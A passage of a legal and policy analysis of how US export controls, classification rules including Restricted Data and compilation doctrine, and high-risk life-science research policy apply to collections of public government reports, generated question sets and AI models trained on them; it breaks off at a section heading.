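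The ITAR's rule on defense services has no such knowledge test for civil penalties. Assisting or training a foreign person in designing, making, repairing or using a military item counts as a defense service. Section 124.1 requires State Department approval for an agreement to provide defense services, even when the American providing them relies only on information in the public domain. The University of Mississippi warns its researchers that the exclusions cover research results but not services such as training foreign nationals on defense articles.

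A US developer that adapts a model to help a foreign air force maintain its aircraft is very likely providing a defense service, even if the model was trained entirely on public manuals. It is much less clear whether a developer provides one when a foreign user asks a general model about a military vehicle. The definition of a defense service does not explicitly require a human to give the assistance, and a model can adapt its advice to the user's equipment and follow up on problems, much as a consultant would. But nobody thinks a publisher provides a defense service by selling a public manual abroad, and a model that summarises the manual for an unknown user does something fairly similar. The comparison with a publisher weakens as the developer tailors the product to military customers.

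The same question arises for nuclear work under Part 810. The Energy Department counts training, consulting and working knowledge as technical assistance. A developer that publishes a general model trained on public reports can cite the exemption for public information. But if the developer helps a foreign client apply the model to the client's nuclear plant, it is also contributing skill, and the exemption may not cover that help.

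These rules are probably the most useful part of export law against the misuse of public information, because they apply whatever the source of the help. But they require an identifiable foreign recipient and, under the EAR, knowledge of what the recipient is doing. They don't cover a domestic user unless that person is a foreign national or is working for someone abroad.

### Controls on model weights

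The United States briefly had an export rule specifically for model weights. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, BIS created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for some companies based in the United States and allied countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

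BIS was partly worried about training data. One of its examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that lowers the barriers to making weapons by giving non-experts protocols and help with troubleshooting. But BIS set its test by the amount of computing used in training, and the category covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

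That test would have missed most models trained on a federal collection. Suppose the million reports in the running example average 20,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 20 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a 100-billion-parameter model on the whole collection once takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. A developer would normally start from an existing model, and the operations already spent on that model could put the new one over the threshold. BIS also included fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of covered weights in the foreign-product part of the rule. What the model had learned from the reports did not matter in either case.

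BIS exempted open weights of any size, which it described as its general practice. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The second exemption follows from the first, since there is little point in stopping a company from exporting a model weaker than one anyone can download. Each stronger open release would therefore have shrunk the set of controlled models. BIS imposed no new limits on using a model through an app or programming interface.

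On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The weights provisions were still in the printed regulations in August 2026.

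BIS formally rescinded the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 has been removed. The new rule concentrates on computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to data centres that supply significant computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

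As of December 2026, the export control category written for model weights no longer exists. Closed weights are still subject to the general rules on destinations, customers and end uses, and would probably count as EAR99 unless they fit another entry on the control list. The Energy Department intends to release its scientific models as open weights, and publishing open weights does not by itself require an export licence under the EAR.

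In October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. BIS had different aims but also left both uncontrolled. An American developer that trains on public reports and publishes the result would face little risk under either approach.

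### The four products under these rules

**The assembled collection.** If every report is lawfully public, the agency can give the collection to a partner with foreign staff, or to a foreign partner, without a licence under the EAR or ITAR. Sanctions and the assistance rules still apply. If one report among the million is restricted, only that report needs a licence, but anyone who exports the whole collection exports that report too, so the record of past reviews is worth having even if the rest of the collection is public.

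Of the 600,000 generated questions and answers, those that repeat facts from the reports are published information in a new format. The others are harder to classify. The figure of 56% for the two paints, for example, appears in no report, so strictly speaking it is unpublished. This is unlikely to matter for paint, which is presumably EAR99, but for a technology on the control list, a newly calculated value might count as unpublished technology. A developer would reply that any competent reader could do the calculation, and that BIS can't have intended to restrict arithmetic on public figures. That seems right for a single percentage, but it is less convincing for an answer that combines a dozen reports and that no engineer had worked out before.

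If the developer keeps the questions as a trade secret, any controlled technology in them remains subject to the EAR, and showing it to a foreign employee could require a licence. If the developer posts them on an open website, they become published and fall outside the EAR. A national laboratory can reach the same result earlier if the work is fundamental research that it intends to publish. The EAR therefore restrict the material most when the fewest people can see it. This makes sense for a system designed to protect secrets, but it means that the EAR provide no check when material is published, which is when the risk of misuse may rise most. The ITAR do provide one, since the State Department expects authorisation before anyone makes controlled technical data public.

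If one item in a thousand involved a listed technology, a specialist would have about 600 to review. That is a small enough job that a laboratory could reasonably do it before release, whether or not the law requires it.

A closed model trained on public reports has no special export category. If the training data included restricted reports, the model's weights are harder to classify, because the model might reproduce controlled passages for anyone who holds them. The safest course is to treat such weights as restrictively as the most sensitive report used to train them, until testing gives some reason to relax the restrictions. Open weights trained on public reports are generally outside the EAR once they are available to everyone.

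When a foreign user sends questions to a model on a US server, the developer has probably not exported the model. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a series of advisory opinions in which BIS found no export when foreigners used hosted software remotely, as long as they could not download it and received no controlled technology. The second condition matters because a model's answer can itself contain technology. An answer that repeats a public report is published information, but if the model has worked out an unpublished fact about a controlled item, the developer may have exported that fact to the user without anyone at the company having seen it. The definitions leave unclear whether a fact that follows from published sources is itself published, and a developer with millions of users could not have lawyers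 check each answer. With open weights, the user runs the model, so the developer transmits no answers that an export rule could cover.

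## Applying classification rules to compilations of public documents

Export rules don't cover published information, however much of it a developer gathers. But under classification rules, an official may classify a set of unclassified facts because of what they reveal together. This is called classification by compilation, and it is the closest thing in existing law to a rule on aggregation risk. For most subjects, though, the power covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to a developer working from its own copies of public reports. Nuclear weapons information is the exception, because Congress put it under a separate law that also applies to private citizens.

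### Who decides what is secret

Most of the rules come from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director treated the order as the source of the current rules. *ISOO Notices*, a list that runs to 4 November 2026, includes no notice of a replacement.

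Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority may classify information for the first time. They may do so only if the government owns, produces or controls the information and it falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, foreign relations and scientific matters relating to national security. Its disclosure must also be reasonably likely to cause damage that the official can identify or describe. An official who has significant doubt must leave the information unclassified.

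Most day-to-day work consists of applying decisions these officials have already made. They record the decisions in a classification guide, which gives a level and a duration for each element of information about a subject. A senior official responsible for the programme must personally approve the guide. The people who apply it, called derivative classifiers, need no classification authority of their own, but they must put their names to their decisions and take training every two years.

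Suppose a government is secretly preparing to host peace talks between two invented countries, Arvia and Belland. Its guide might include these lines:

| Element of information | Level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The government is willing to mediate in foreign disputes | Unclassified | None |
| The government will host talks between Arvia and Belland | Secret | Until the talks end |
| Dates when the state guest house is closed to visitors | Unclassified | None |
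| Languages of the interpreters hired | Unclassified | None |
| Guest-house dates together with the interpreters' languages | Secret | Until the talks end |

The last line lets a derivative classifier handle that compilation directly. Without it, the question might have to go to someone with original classification authority. A 2017 notice explains when this is necessary and who must decide, according to the summary in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*.

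A person screening a collection for AI training would usually be a derivative classifier at most, so they could act only on combinations that a guide's writers had anticipated. Software that predicts classification levels has a similar limit if it learns from past decisions. A private developer is even more limited because it often can't see the guides. For example, agencies must restrict even the unclassified parts of the Energy Department's nuclear guides to people who need them.

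### The compilation test

The order defines a compilation as an aggregation of "preexisting unclassified items of information". Section 1.7(e) allows an official to classify a compilation if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

Consider three unclassified facts about the invented government:

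- The state guest house is closed to visitors from 3 to 7 May.
- The foreign ministry has hired two Arvian and two Bellandish interpreters for that week.
- The government's chief mediator has cancelled a public lecture on 4 May.

Together, the three facts suggest that Arvia and Belland are about to hold talks at the guest house, though no single fact reveals this. The government produced all three, and foreign relations is one of the eight categories. An official can also describe the damage disclosure would cause, since both delegations have said they will stay home if the news gets out. The official may therefore classify the list. The guest house can still announce its closure on its website, because each fact on its own remains unclassified.

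Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the interpreters' contract read "for the Arvia-Belland talks", the contract alone would reveal the secret, and officials should have classified it without relying on section 1.7(e). If a newspaper had already reported the talks, an official would struggle to identify further damage from the list. Adding a thousand unrelated closures and contracts would lengthen the list without revealing anything new, so size alone does not justify classifying a compilation.

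The order does not specify how strong the inference has to be or who has to be able to draw it. Three facts about a guest house might indicate talks or a language course. An experienced diplomat would infer more from them than a tourist, and a model trained on every contract the ministry ever signed might infer more than the diplomat. Two officials applying the same wording to a collection could therefore reach different answers if one considers what a human analyst would notice and the other assumes a capable model.

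The public works agency's million reports would almost certainly fail the test. Searching them together might show that one brand of paint fails early on coastal bridges, which no single report states. That is an additional relationship, but knowing it doesn't damage national security. An agency with detailed reports on the weaknesses of important infrastructure would face a harder decision, because infrastructure vulnerabilities are in one of the eight categories.

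Some specialists doubt that compilation is a sound reason to classify anything. A handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists argues that, in principle, compilations of unclassified information would seem not to merit classification. Its author acknowledges that classifiers often classify them anyway, typically because putting obscure items side by side makes a secret obvious, but considers compilation the wrong explanation then. The example supports this view, since the talks were secret before anyone made the list.

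The argument is weaker when a compilation reveals something that nobody in the government knew. No classification guide could list it, so an official with original classification authority would have to recognise its importance without guidance. A model searching for patterns across decades of reports seems more likely than a human reader to make such discoveries.

### Reports that are already public

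Section 1.7(b) bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This covers a study of how salt reacts with paint, but not routine inspection and test reports, which aren't basic research.

Section 1.7(c) makes it difficult to reclassify information once the government has declassified and properly released it. The agency head must personally approve the reclassification in writing, after deciding document by document that it is necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage. The agency must also promptly report the action to the National Security Advisor and the director of ISOO. If the document is at the National Archives and has been open to the public, the Archivist suspends access while the ISOO director decides whether to approve the reclassification.

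The agency must also be able to recover the information reasonably "without bringing undue attention" to it. This is close to impossible for a report that has been online for ten years. The section is written for declassified material, and most of the reports in a civilian collection were never classified, but an agency trying to classify one for the first time would have the same practical problem.

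Classification by compilation lets the individual documents stay public while the agency classifies only its own assembled copy. However, anyone with enough storage could build the same collection from the public originals, while the agency's partners would need security clearances and approved computers to use the official version. The agency would also have to protect many reports on harmless subjects, such as paint, to protect a few sensitive ones. It would usually do better to move the reports on the sensitive subject into a separate file, which is close to what the order already recommends for documents that are mostly unclassified.

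### Restricted Data and Part 1045

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of nuclear technology from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Congress called the protected information Restricted Data and rewrote the law in 1954. The current definition covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

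This definition applies no matter who produced the data. Other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but data that fit the definition are Restricted Data from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen worked them out. People therefore call them "born secret" or "born classified". In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations reported on Restricted Data alongside secrecy orders for patents and controls on private cryptography, two other areas in which the government had tried to restrict ideas that originated outside it. An appendix by the historian Richard Hewlett traced the born-classified concept.

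The detailed rules, which apply across the government, are in Part 1045 of the Energy Department's regulations. The department rewrote them in its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The current text is in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It is milder than the phrase "born secret" suggests, since officials presume that basic science, engineering and medicine are unclassified, along with most information about civilian power reactors.

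The director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify new information by weighing factors including whether it is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the director can't classify it. But new information that fits the statutory definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director decides.

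Part 1045 separates two ideas that section 1.7(e) of the order puts together. Classification by association applies when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. Classification by compilation applies when a large number of often similar items gain enough value from their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to merit protection. Association corresponds fairly well to inference risk, and compilation to aggregation risk. The pump's efficiency resembles an association, and the company phone list resembles a compilation.

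The nuclear rule on compilation is therefore broader than section 1.7(e) of the executive order, which requires a collection to reveal an additional relationship. Under Part 1045, it may be enough that a collection is unusually complete or well organised. Agencies clean and organise collections to prepare them for training, so the preparation itself could bring a collection under this rule. A trained human classifier may decide alone if a guide covers the compilation. Otherwise the decision on Restricted Data goes to the director. Officials never mark the individual parts of material classified this way, so a screener couldn't make it safe by deleting marked paragraphs.

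The department accepts that open literature may contain information that is still classified. An unauthorised release does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, but the department will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is authoritative enough. However, the director can't classify new information in a subject area that the department has already declassified if that information has been widely disseminated in the open literature.

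People with access to Restricted Data also must not confirm or expand on the accuracy or classification status of anything in the open literature that they suspect is restricted. A cleared expert who visibly removes one report during screening may confirm that it matters, and one who corrects the answer key during question generation may confirm which public statements are true. On a subject like this, it is safer to send the whole file for classification review or leave the subject out.

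The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule from May, would have ended Part 1045 after five years unless the Secretary extended it. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) explains that the department withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments but left an identical proposal pending. If Part 1045 lapsed, the law would still define Restricted Data, but the rules on association, compilation and open literature would no longer apply.

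### The Progressive case

*United States v. Progressive* is the best-known dispute over whether Restricted Data can come from public sources. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and read unclassified material. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling public debate. After failing to persuade the editors to cut the draft, the government went to court in March to stop publication.

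The government accepted that much of the material was public but argued that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted from the case in Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*). The editors replied that a writer who uses only open sources can't give away a secret, and that the First Amendment forbids the government to censor an article in advance.

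Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He didn't think the article was a set of instructions, but thought it might help a country with the necessary industry move faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom to publish for a time, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government seek an injunction against someone about to disclose Restricted Data.

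While the magazine appealed, a researcher for the defence found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government replied that officials had declassified them by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

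No appeals court ruled on the dispute. The trial judge's preliminary injunction was provisional and doesn't bind other courts, so the case left open whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's idea secret from birth, and whether facts that are each public can become Restricted Data when someone combines them. It also left open how much it matters that the government itself had put sensitive reports on a library shelf.

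Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, see a high chance that a court would find a developer liable if its model produced Restricted Data from public sources. That seems too confident, because the precedent, United States v. Progressive, is thin and the developer would have a serious constitutional defence. But Judge Warren reasoned in that case that wrongly allowing publication could do far more harm than wrongly blocking it. That reasoning would probably appeal to another judge faced with a credible weapons secret, and the part of the Atomic Energy Act he applied is still in force.

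The injunction also did little to keep the information secret. It held back one magazine for about six months, while the publicity encouraged other people to look for the same answers. A court that wanted to stop the spread of a set of open weights would have to act before their release.

### The mosaic argument in court

The government has had more success with a narrower argument, that it may refuse to release a harmless-looking fact because an adversary could combine it with others. Morton Halperin, a former national security official, requested the names of private lawyers who worked for the CIA and the fees it paid them. The agency argued that a foreign intelligence service could use such details to trace secret operations. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), a federal appeals court agreed, comparing each fact to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

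The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court held that the agency could withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because an observer might use them to work out who the researchers were.

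Judges rarely reject such claims. According to the FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, an agency will probably win if its sworn explanation is plausible, logical and reasonably specific, unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Judges can read the disputed records in private, which sometimes affects the outcome. One court that did so found that the FBI had improperly blacked out unclassified information in a document about a public seminar.

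In a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, the legal scholar David Pozen criticised how agencies and courts had come to use the mosaic argument. He accepted that intelligence services work by combining scraps of information. But an agency can always suppose that an unknown adversary holds the other pieces, so neither a requester nor a judge can show that the claim is wrong. Because almost any fact might be part of some mosaic, the argument also gives agencies an easy excuse for hiding something embarrassing. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely.

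The government had used the argument more widely after the attacks of September 2001, including to close deportation hearings. In 2002 one federal appeals court accepted the argument for closing hearings and another rejected it, partly because the second court could see no limit to the argument.

The government replies that secrecy leaves it no better way to proceed. An agency that described the complete mosaic to prove its point would reveal it to the adversary. Judges see one case at a time and don't know what foreign services already have. Nobody can undo a wrongly ordered release, but a requester who wrongly loses can ask again in ten years. These are good reasons for some deference, but they don't answer the complaint about abuse, since an agency acting in bad faith would give the same explanation. Part of a mosaic claim is now easier to check than it was in 2005, because an agency can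 give a model the public pieces and see what it infers.

These cases allow the government to keep back a piece it still holds, but not to control pieces that are already public, so they are of limited use to someone screening a public collection.

Classification rules could matter for material an agency generates from a collection. Suppose a public works agency generates 600,000 questions and answers, and a journalist requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption at issue in *Halperin* covers properly classified information, so the agency couldn't use it just because the set seemed risky. It would have to classify the material or find another exemption. Section 1.7(d) of the executive order allows an agency to classify undisclosed information after a request arrives, but only document by document and with the personal involvement of a senior official.

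### A compilation made by a private developer

If a developer downloads the million reports itself and assembles them on its own computers, no official can classify the result under Executive Order 13526, because the government doesn't own, produce or control it. This remains true even if an official has validly classified an identical copy held by the agency.

The position changes when a company works for the government, because the order covers information produced "by or for" the United States. That would normally include a collection that a contractor cleans under a federal contract. Contractors and grantees who create something they believe needs classification must also protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

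Whether the duty applies to companies in the Genesis Mission therefore depends largely on the wording of their agreements. The memorandums of understanding may not make a company's work "for" the government, but a contract to process a particular collection probably would. An agency that wants the duty to apply should say so in the contract and name the office that will receive the material.

Part 1045 applies to private developers because it covers any person, including a company, who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give details.

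It is unclear how this fits with the idea that such data are secret from birth. The Secretary's decision may only confirm that the data were already secret, or it may be what makes them secret, in which case the developer may have been free to publish until then. A cautious developer wouldn't rely on the second reading, especially since anyone who plans to release material that may contain Restricted Data must first submit it to the Energy Department for review. On its face, that requirement would cover a company about to publish weights that might contain such data, though it will rarely concern developers who work only with reports on subjects like bridges and pumps.

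### Generated questions, weights and outputs

Questions that a model writes from classified reports are a simple case because they must carry the markings of their sources, even when they reword the text. The order defines derivative classification to include "generating in new form information that is already classified", which describes question generation fairly well.

The rules are harder to apply to questions written from unclassified reports. The 56% difference between two paints isn't a "preexisting" item, so a set of such answers may not be a compilation as the order defines it. An official would have to treat each sensitive answer as new information and apply the ordinary standards to it. If each answer is harmless but the full set reveals something more, section 1.7(e) could apply to the set, because the answers would by then be preexisting items. An agency would therefore need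 to review the generated questions both individually and as a set, even if it had already reviewed the reports.

A model's weights could count as classified information under either system. The order covers information "regardless of its physical form", as long as the government owns, produces or controls it. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If users can extract a classified passage from a model, its weights fit that definition quite well.

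It is much less clear whether weights contain a secret that was absent from the training data but that the model could derive. A physics student may be able to derive restricted information without being considered a classified document, but weights, unlike a student, can be copied many times. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them, but that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret if the developer can stop the model from communicating that information. This distinction makes sense for the offence of communicating Restricted Data, since a closed model with good filters may never communicate any. It fits the definition of classified matter less well, because a document locked in a safe still contains its information.

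Whether a model's outputs can be classified depends on who runs it. When a national laboratory runs a model for its own work, the answers are government information and an official could classify any of them. The laboratory could have classifiers check the logged answers on sensitive subjects. When a private company's model answers a member of the public, the executive order normally doesn't apply.

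The Atomic Energy Act might still apply to a model's answer, and neither the company nor the user may realise that the answer contains Restricted Data. Criminal liability requires intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson argue that a company's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove that it had reason to believe this. If courts agreed, companies that test their models and publish the results would take a larger legal risk than companies that don't test, which would be bad for safety.

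Any attempt to restrict a private model would also raise First Amendment questions. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard a limit on a model's open release as prior restraint, the advance censorship at issue in the *Progressive* case. They see the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, though no higher court has tested how far it applies to privately produced ideas.

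Federal guidance has not yet settled these questions. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (March 2026) tells agencies how to use AI with classified and controlled information. Staff may not enter either kind into a system connected to the internet or otherwise outside the approved environment. Agencies should involve their classification staff in deciding what a system may handle, and should update their policies to match. This is sensible advice about what goes into a model, but the notice does not discuss unclassified documents that become sensitive when combined, or whether a model's weights and answers can be classified. It does state that the executive order applies in full when agencies use AI, so section 1.7(e) covers collections assembled by software as well as those assembled by people.

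Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and to give smaller developers a regular way to have their models checked. Large companies can talk to officials privately, but a small team fine-tuning an open model may not know whom to ask. For now, such a team can write to the Energy Department's Office of Classification, which accepts questions about its policies from anyone and tries to answer within 60 days.

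## Applying dual-use research review to biological reports and data

Export controls and classification don't cover most published biology. Since 2012 the US government has had a separate review for dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. This review usually doesn't cover a model trained on biological reports, because the reviewers assess laboratory work and training a model involves none.

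### What the reviewers assess

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) has the most recent definition of dual use research of concern (DURC). Research is DURC if experts can reasonably anticipate that it will provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably anticipated" means that people with the relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident of it, but a technically possible outcome doesn't count if it is highly unlikely.

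This definition includes knowledge and information, so on its own it could cover a lot of written material. But reviewers applied it only after checking two narrower criteria, first which microorganism or toxin the project involved, and then what the experiment was likely to do to it. A project that did not meet both criteria was outside the mandatory review, however worrying its results might be.

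The lead researcher makes the first assessment. A committee at the university or laboratory then weighs the risks against the benefits and helps write a plan to reduce the risks, which can limit how the team communicates its results. The agency paying for the work makes the final decision. Researchers must also keep reassessing the work throughout the project, because experiments can have unexpected results.

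The main penalty for ignoring these requirements is the loss of federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026, explains that no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable legal penalties come from a separate programme covering certain dangerous agents and toxins.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

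In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on avian influenza to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had helped fund both projects. The experiments were already finished when the government asked its biosecurity advisory board whether the journals should publish the papers. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

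Officials then looked for a workable way to send the full details only to scientists who needed them, but did not find one. Fouchier had already described the research at a conference, and the journals had sent the manuscripts to reviewers. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

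The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the final manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and challenged the requirement in court. An appeals court ended the case in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper was basic research exempt from export control.

Supporters of publication argued that public health laboratories needed the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents thought a few details would help a malicious reader more than anyone else. Both arguments were reasonable, but the board heard them long after the more useful decision, whether to do the experiments and under what conditions, had passed. By then it could only recommend publishing, cutting or delaying the papers.

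The government issued its first DURC policy in the same week as the board's March meeting, and moved the main review to the funding stage. Review at that stage works for proposed experiments but doesn't cover existing reports, such as one that has been in a library since 1965.

### From lists of agents to a general test

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded for projects that combined any of 15 listed agents and toxins with any of seven kinds of experimental effect. A 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to set up their own review committees. A 2017 framework added review by the funding department for projects likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the health department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

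In May 2024 the Biden administration merged these policies into one with two categories. Category 1 covered a longer list of agents and nine kinds of effect, and Category 2 covered work that could produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for it to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety staff had judged the 2024 policy and describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded.

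*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy and the three before it, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The term DURC now appears mainly in the titles of the old policies, though the concern behind it is much the same.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Listed agents and toxins, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent, judged by risk |
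| What happens to the riskiest work | Extra review and a plan to reduce the risk | No federal funding |
| Borderline work | The institution and the agency decide | An independent body reviews it before funding |
| Privately funded work at a federally funded institution | The institution oversees it, where the agency can require this | The institution evaluates it and reports any that qualifies each year |
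| Purely computational work | Voluntary review | Not prohibited, unless a country or organisation "of concern" is involved |

Much of the new system may not be running yet. NIH told researchers in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. The government had until 18 October to create the independent review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions, but it is unclear whether it met either deadline. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

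SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation thought vague language could complicate the rules. A laboratory with a borderline project might therefore struggle to get a firm answer in December 2026.

### Why training on old reports usually falls outside

Suppose the public works agency's million reports include 3,000 on mould in bridge timbers. Under the 2026 policy, biological agents include microorganisms that damage materials, so the mould may well qualify. A developer uses one model to write questions about which treatments worked and trains another to answer them.

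The policy covers research "with a biological agent", but this project uses reports about mould, and nobody in it grows, alters or handles the mould itself. The original experiments ended decades ago, many of them long before 2012, so there is no proposal to review and no continuing work to stop. Until July 2026, the policy was also hard to apply because a mould that rots timber was unlikely to be on any list of dangerous agents.

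The policy also places no duty on a company that pays for the training itself and receives no federal life-science money. The government strongly encourages such companies to do equivalent reviews of risky biological research and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. A developer that depends on federal contracts might take that warning seriously, but it concerns research the policy describes, which doesn't include the mould project.

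These limits were sensible for laboratory work because a committee can stop an experiment or change its design, and someone is clearly responsible for it. Asking the same committee to approve what a scientist reads would have been strange in 2014.

### The argument that review does apply

However, both policies define life-science research to include bioinformatics and "all disciplines, methodologies, and applications of biology", so training a model on a large set of biological reports could easily count. The 2026 policy requires an institution that receives federal life-science funds to evaluate all its life-science research against the definitions of risky work, whoever pays for it. It covers researchers at the national laboratories, including laboratories run by contractors, and it counts a company as a research institution if the company does life-science research. A company that accepts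 a life-science award under the Genesis Mission would therefore probably have to evaluate all its life-science research too.

The 2026 policy also requires researchers applying for funding to consider "informational" risks, and it counts an information hazard among the serious consequences that can make research dangerous. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that it should check whether the questions and answers it generates create such a hazard.

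But the information hazard is only half of the test. Reviewers consider consequences only for research with a biological agent that could produce one of the listed effects, so they don't consider them for a project with no agent. The government also said explicitly that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use models to design new forms of biological agents. It is therefore hard to argue that the policy forbids answering questions about old reports.

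Training a model on biological reports may still need review even if it isn't prohibited. The duty to evaluate all life-science research has no exception for computational work, so a national laboratory that does this training should probably make the check and record it. In most cases the check would take a few minutes and wouldn't restrict the project.

The exception for entities of concern has more force. These entities are countries, institutions and individuals that the government is to name on published lists. It won't fund life-science research conducted in a listed country, or abroad by a listed institution or person. A federally funded project to train a biology model jointly with one of them is therefore prohibited, even if it involves no laboratory work. The exception probably doesn't cover publishing open weights that a foreign institute later downloads, since the institute took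 no part in the research.

The 2024 policy came closer to covering AI training by encouraging institutions to review computational research, whoever funded it, if the work could result in models "directly enabling" the design of a new or enhanced agent. Institutions were also to plan, where appropriate, how to share any related datasets responsibly. A general science model trained on old reports would probably not have met the "directly enabling" test, because it helps users with many subjects rather than designing anything directly. The review was also voluntary, and the replacement policy dropped it.

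Under the White House's high-risk life sciences policy, its science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as an oversight body, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop anything.

The mandatory review begins when someone proposes to make a model's design in a laboratory. There is a good argument for waiting until then. As the Congressional Research Service points out, someone has to synthesise and test a computer's design before anyone knows whether it works, and many designs may fail. Reviewing every model that might contribute to a design would take a great deal of effort for little result. But waiting for a proposal misses people who intend harm, because they won't submit one.

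### What the National Academies recommended

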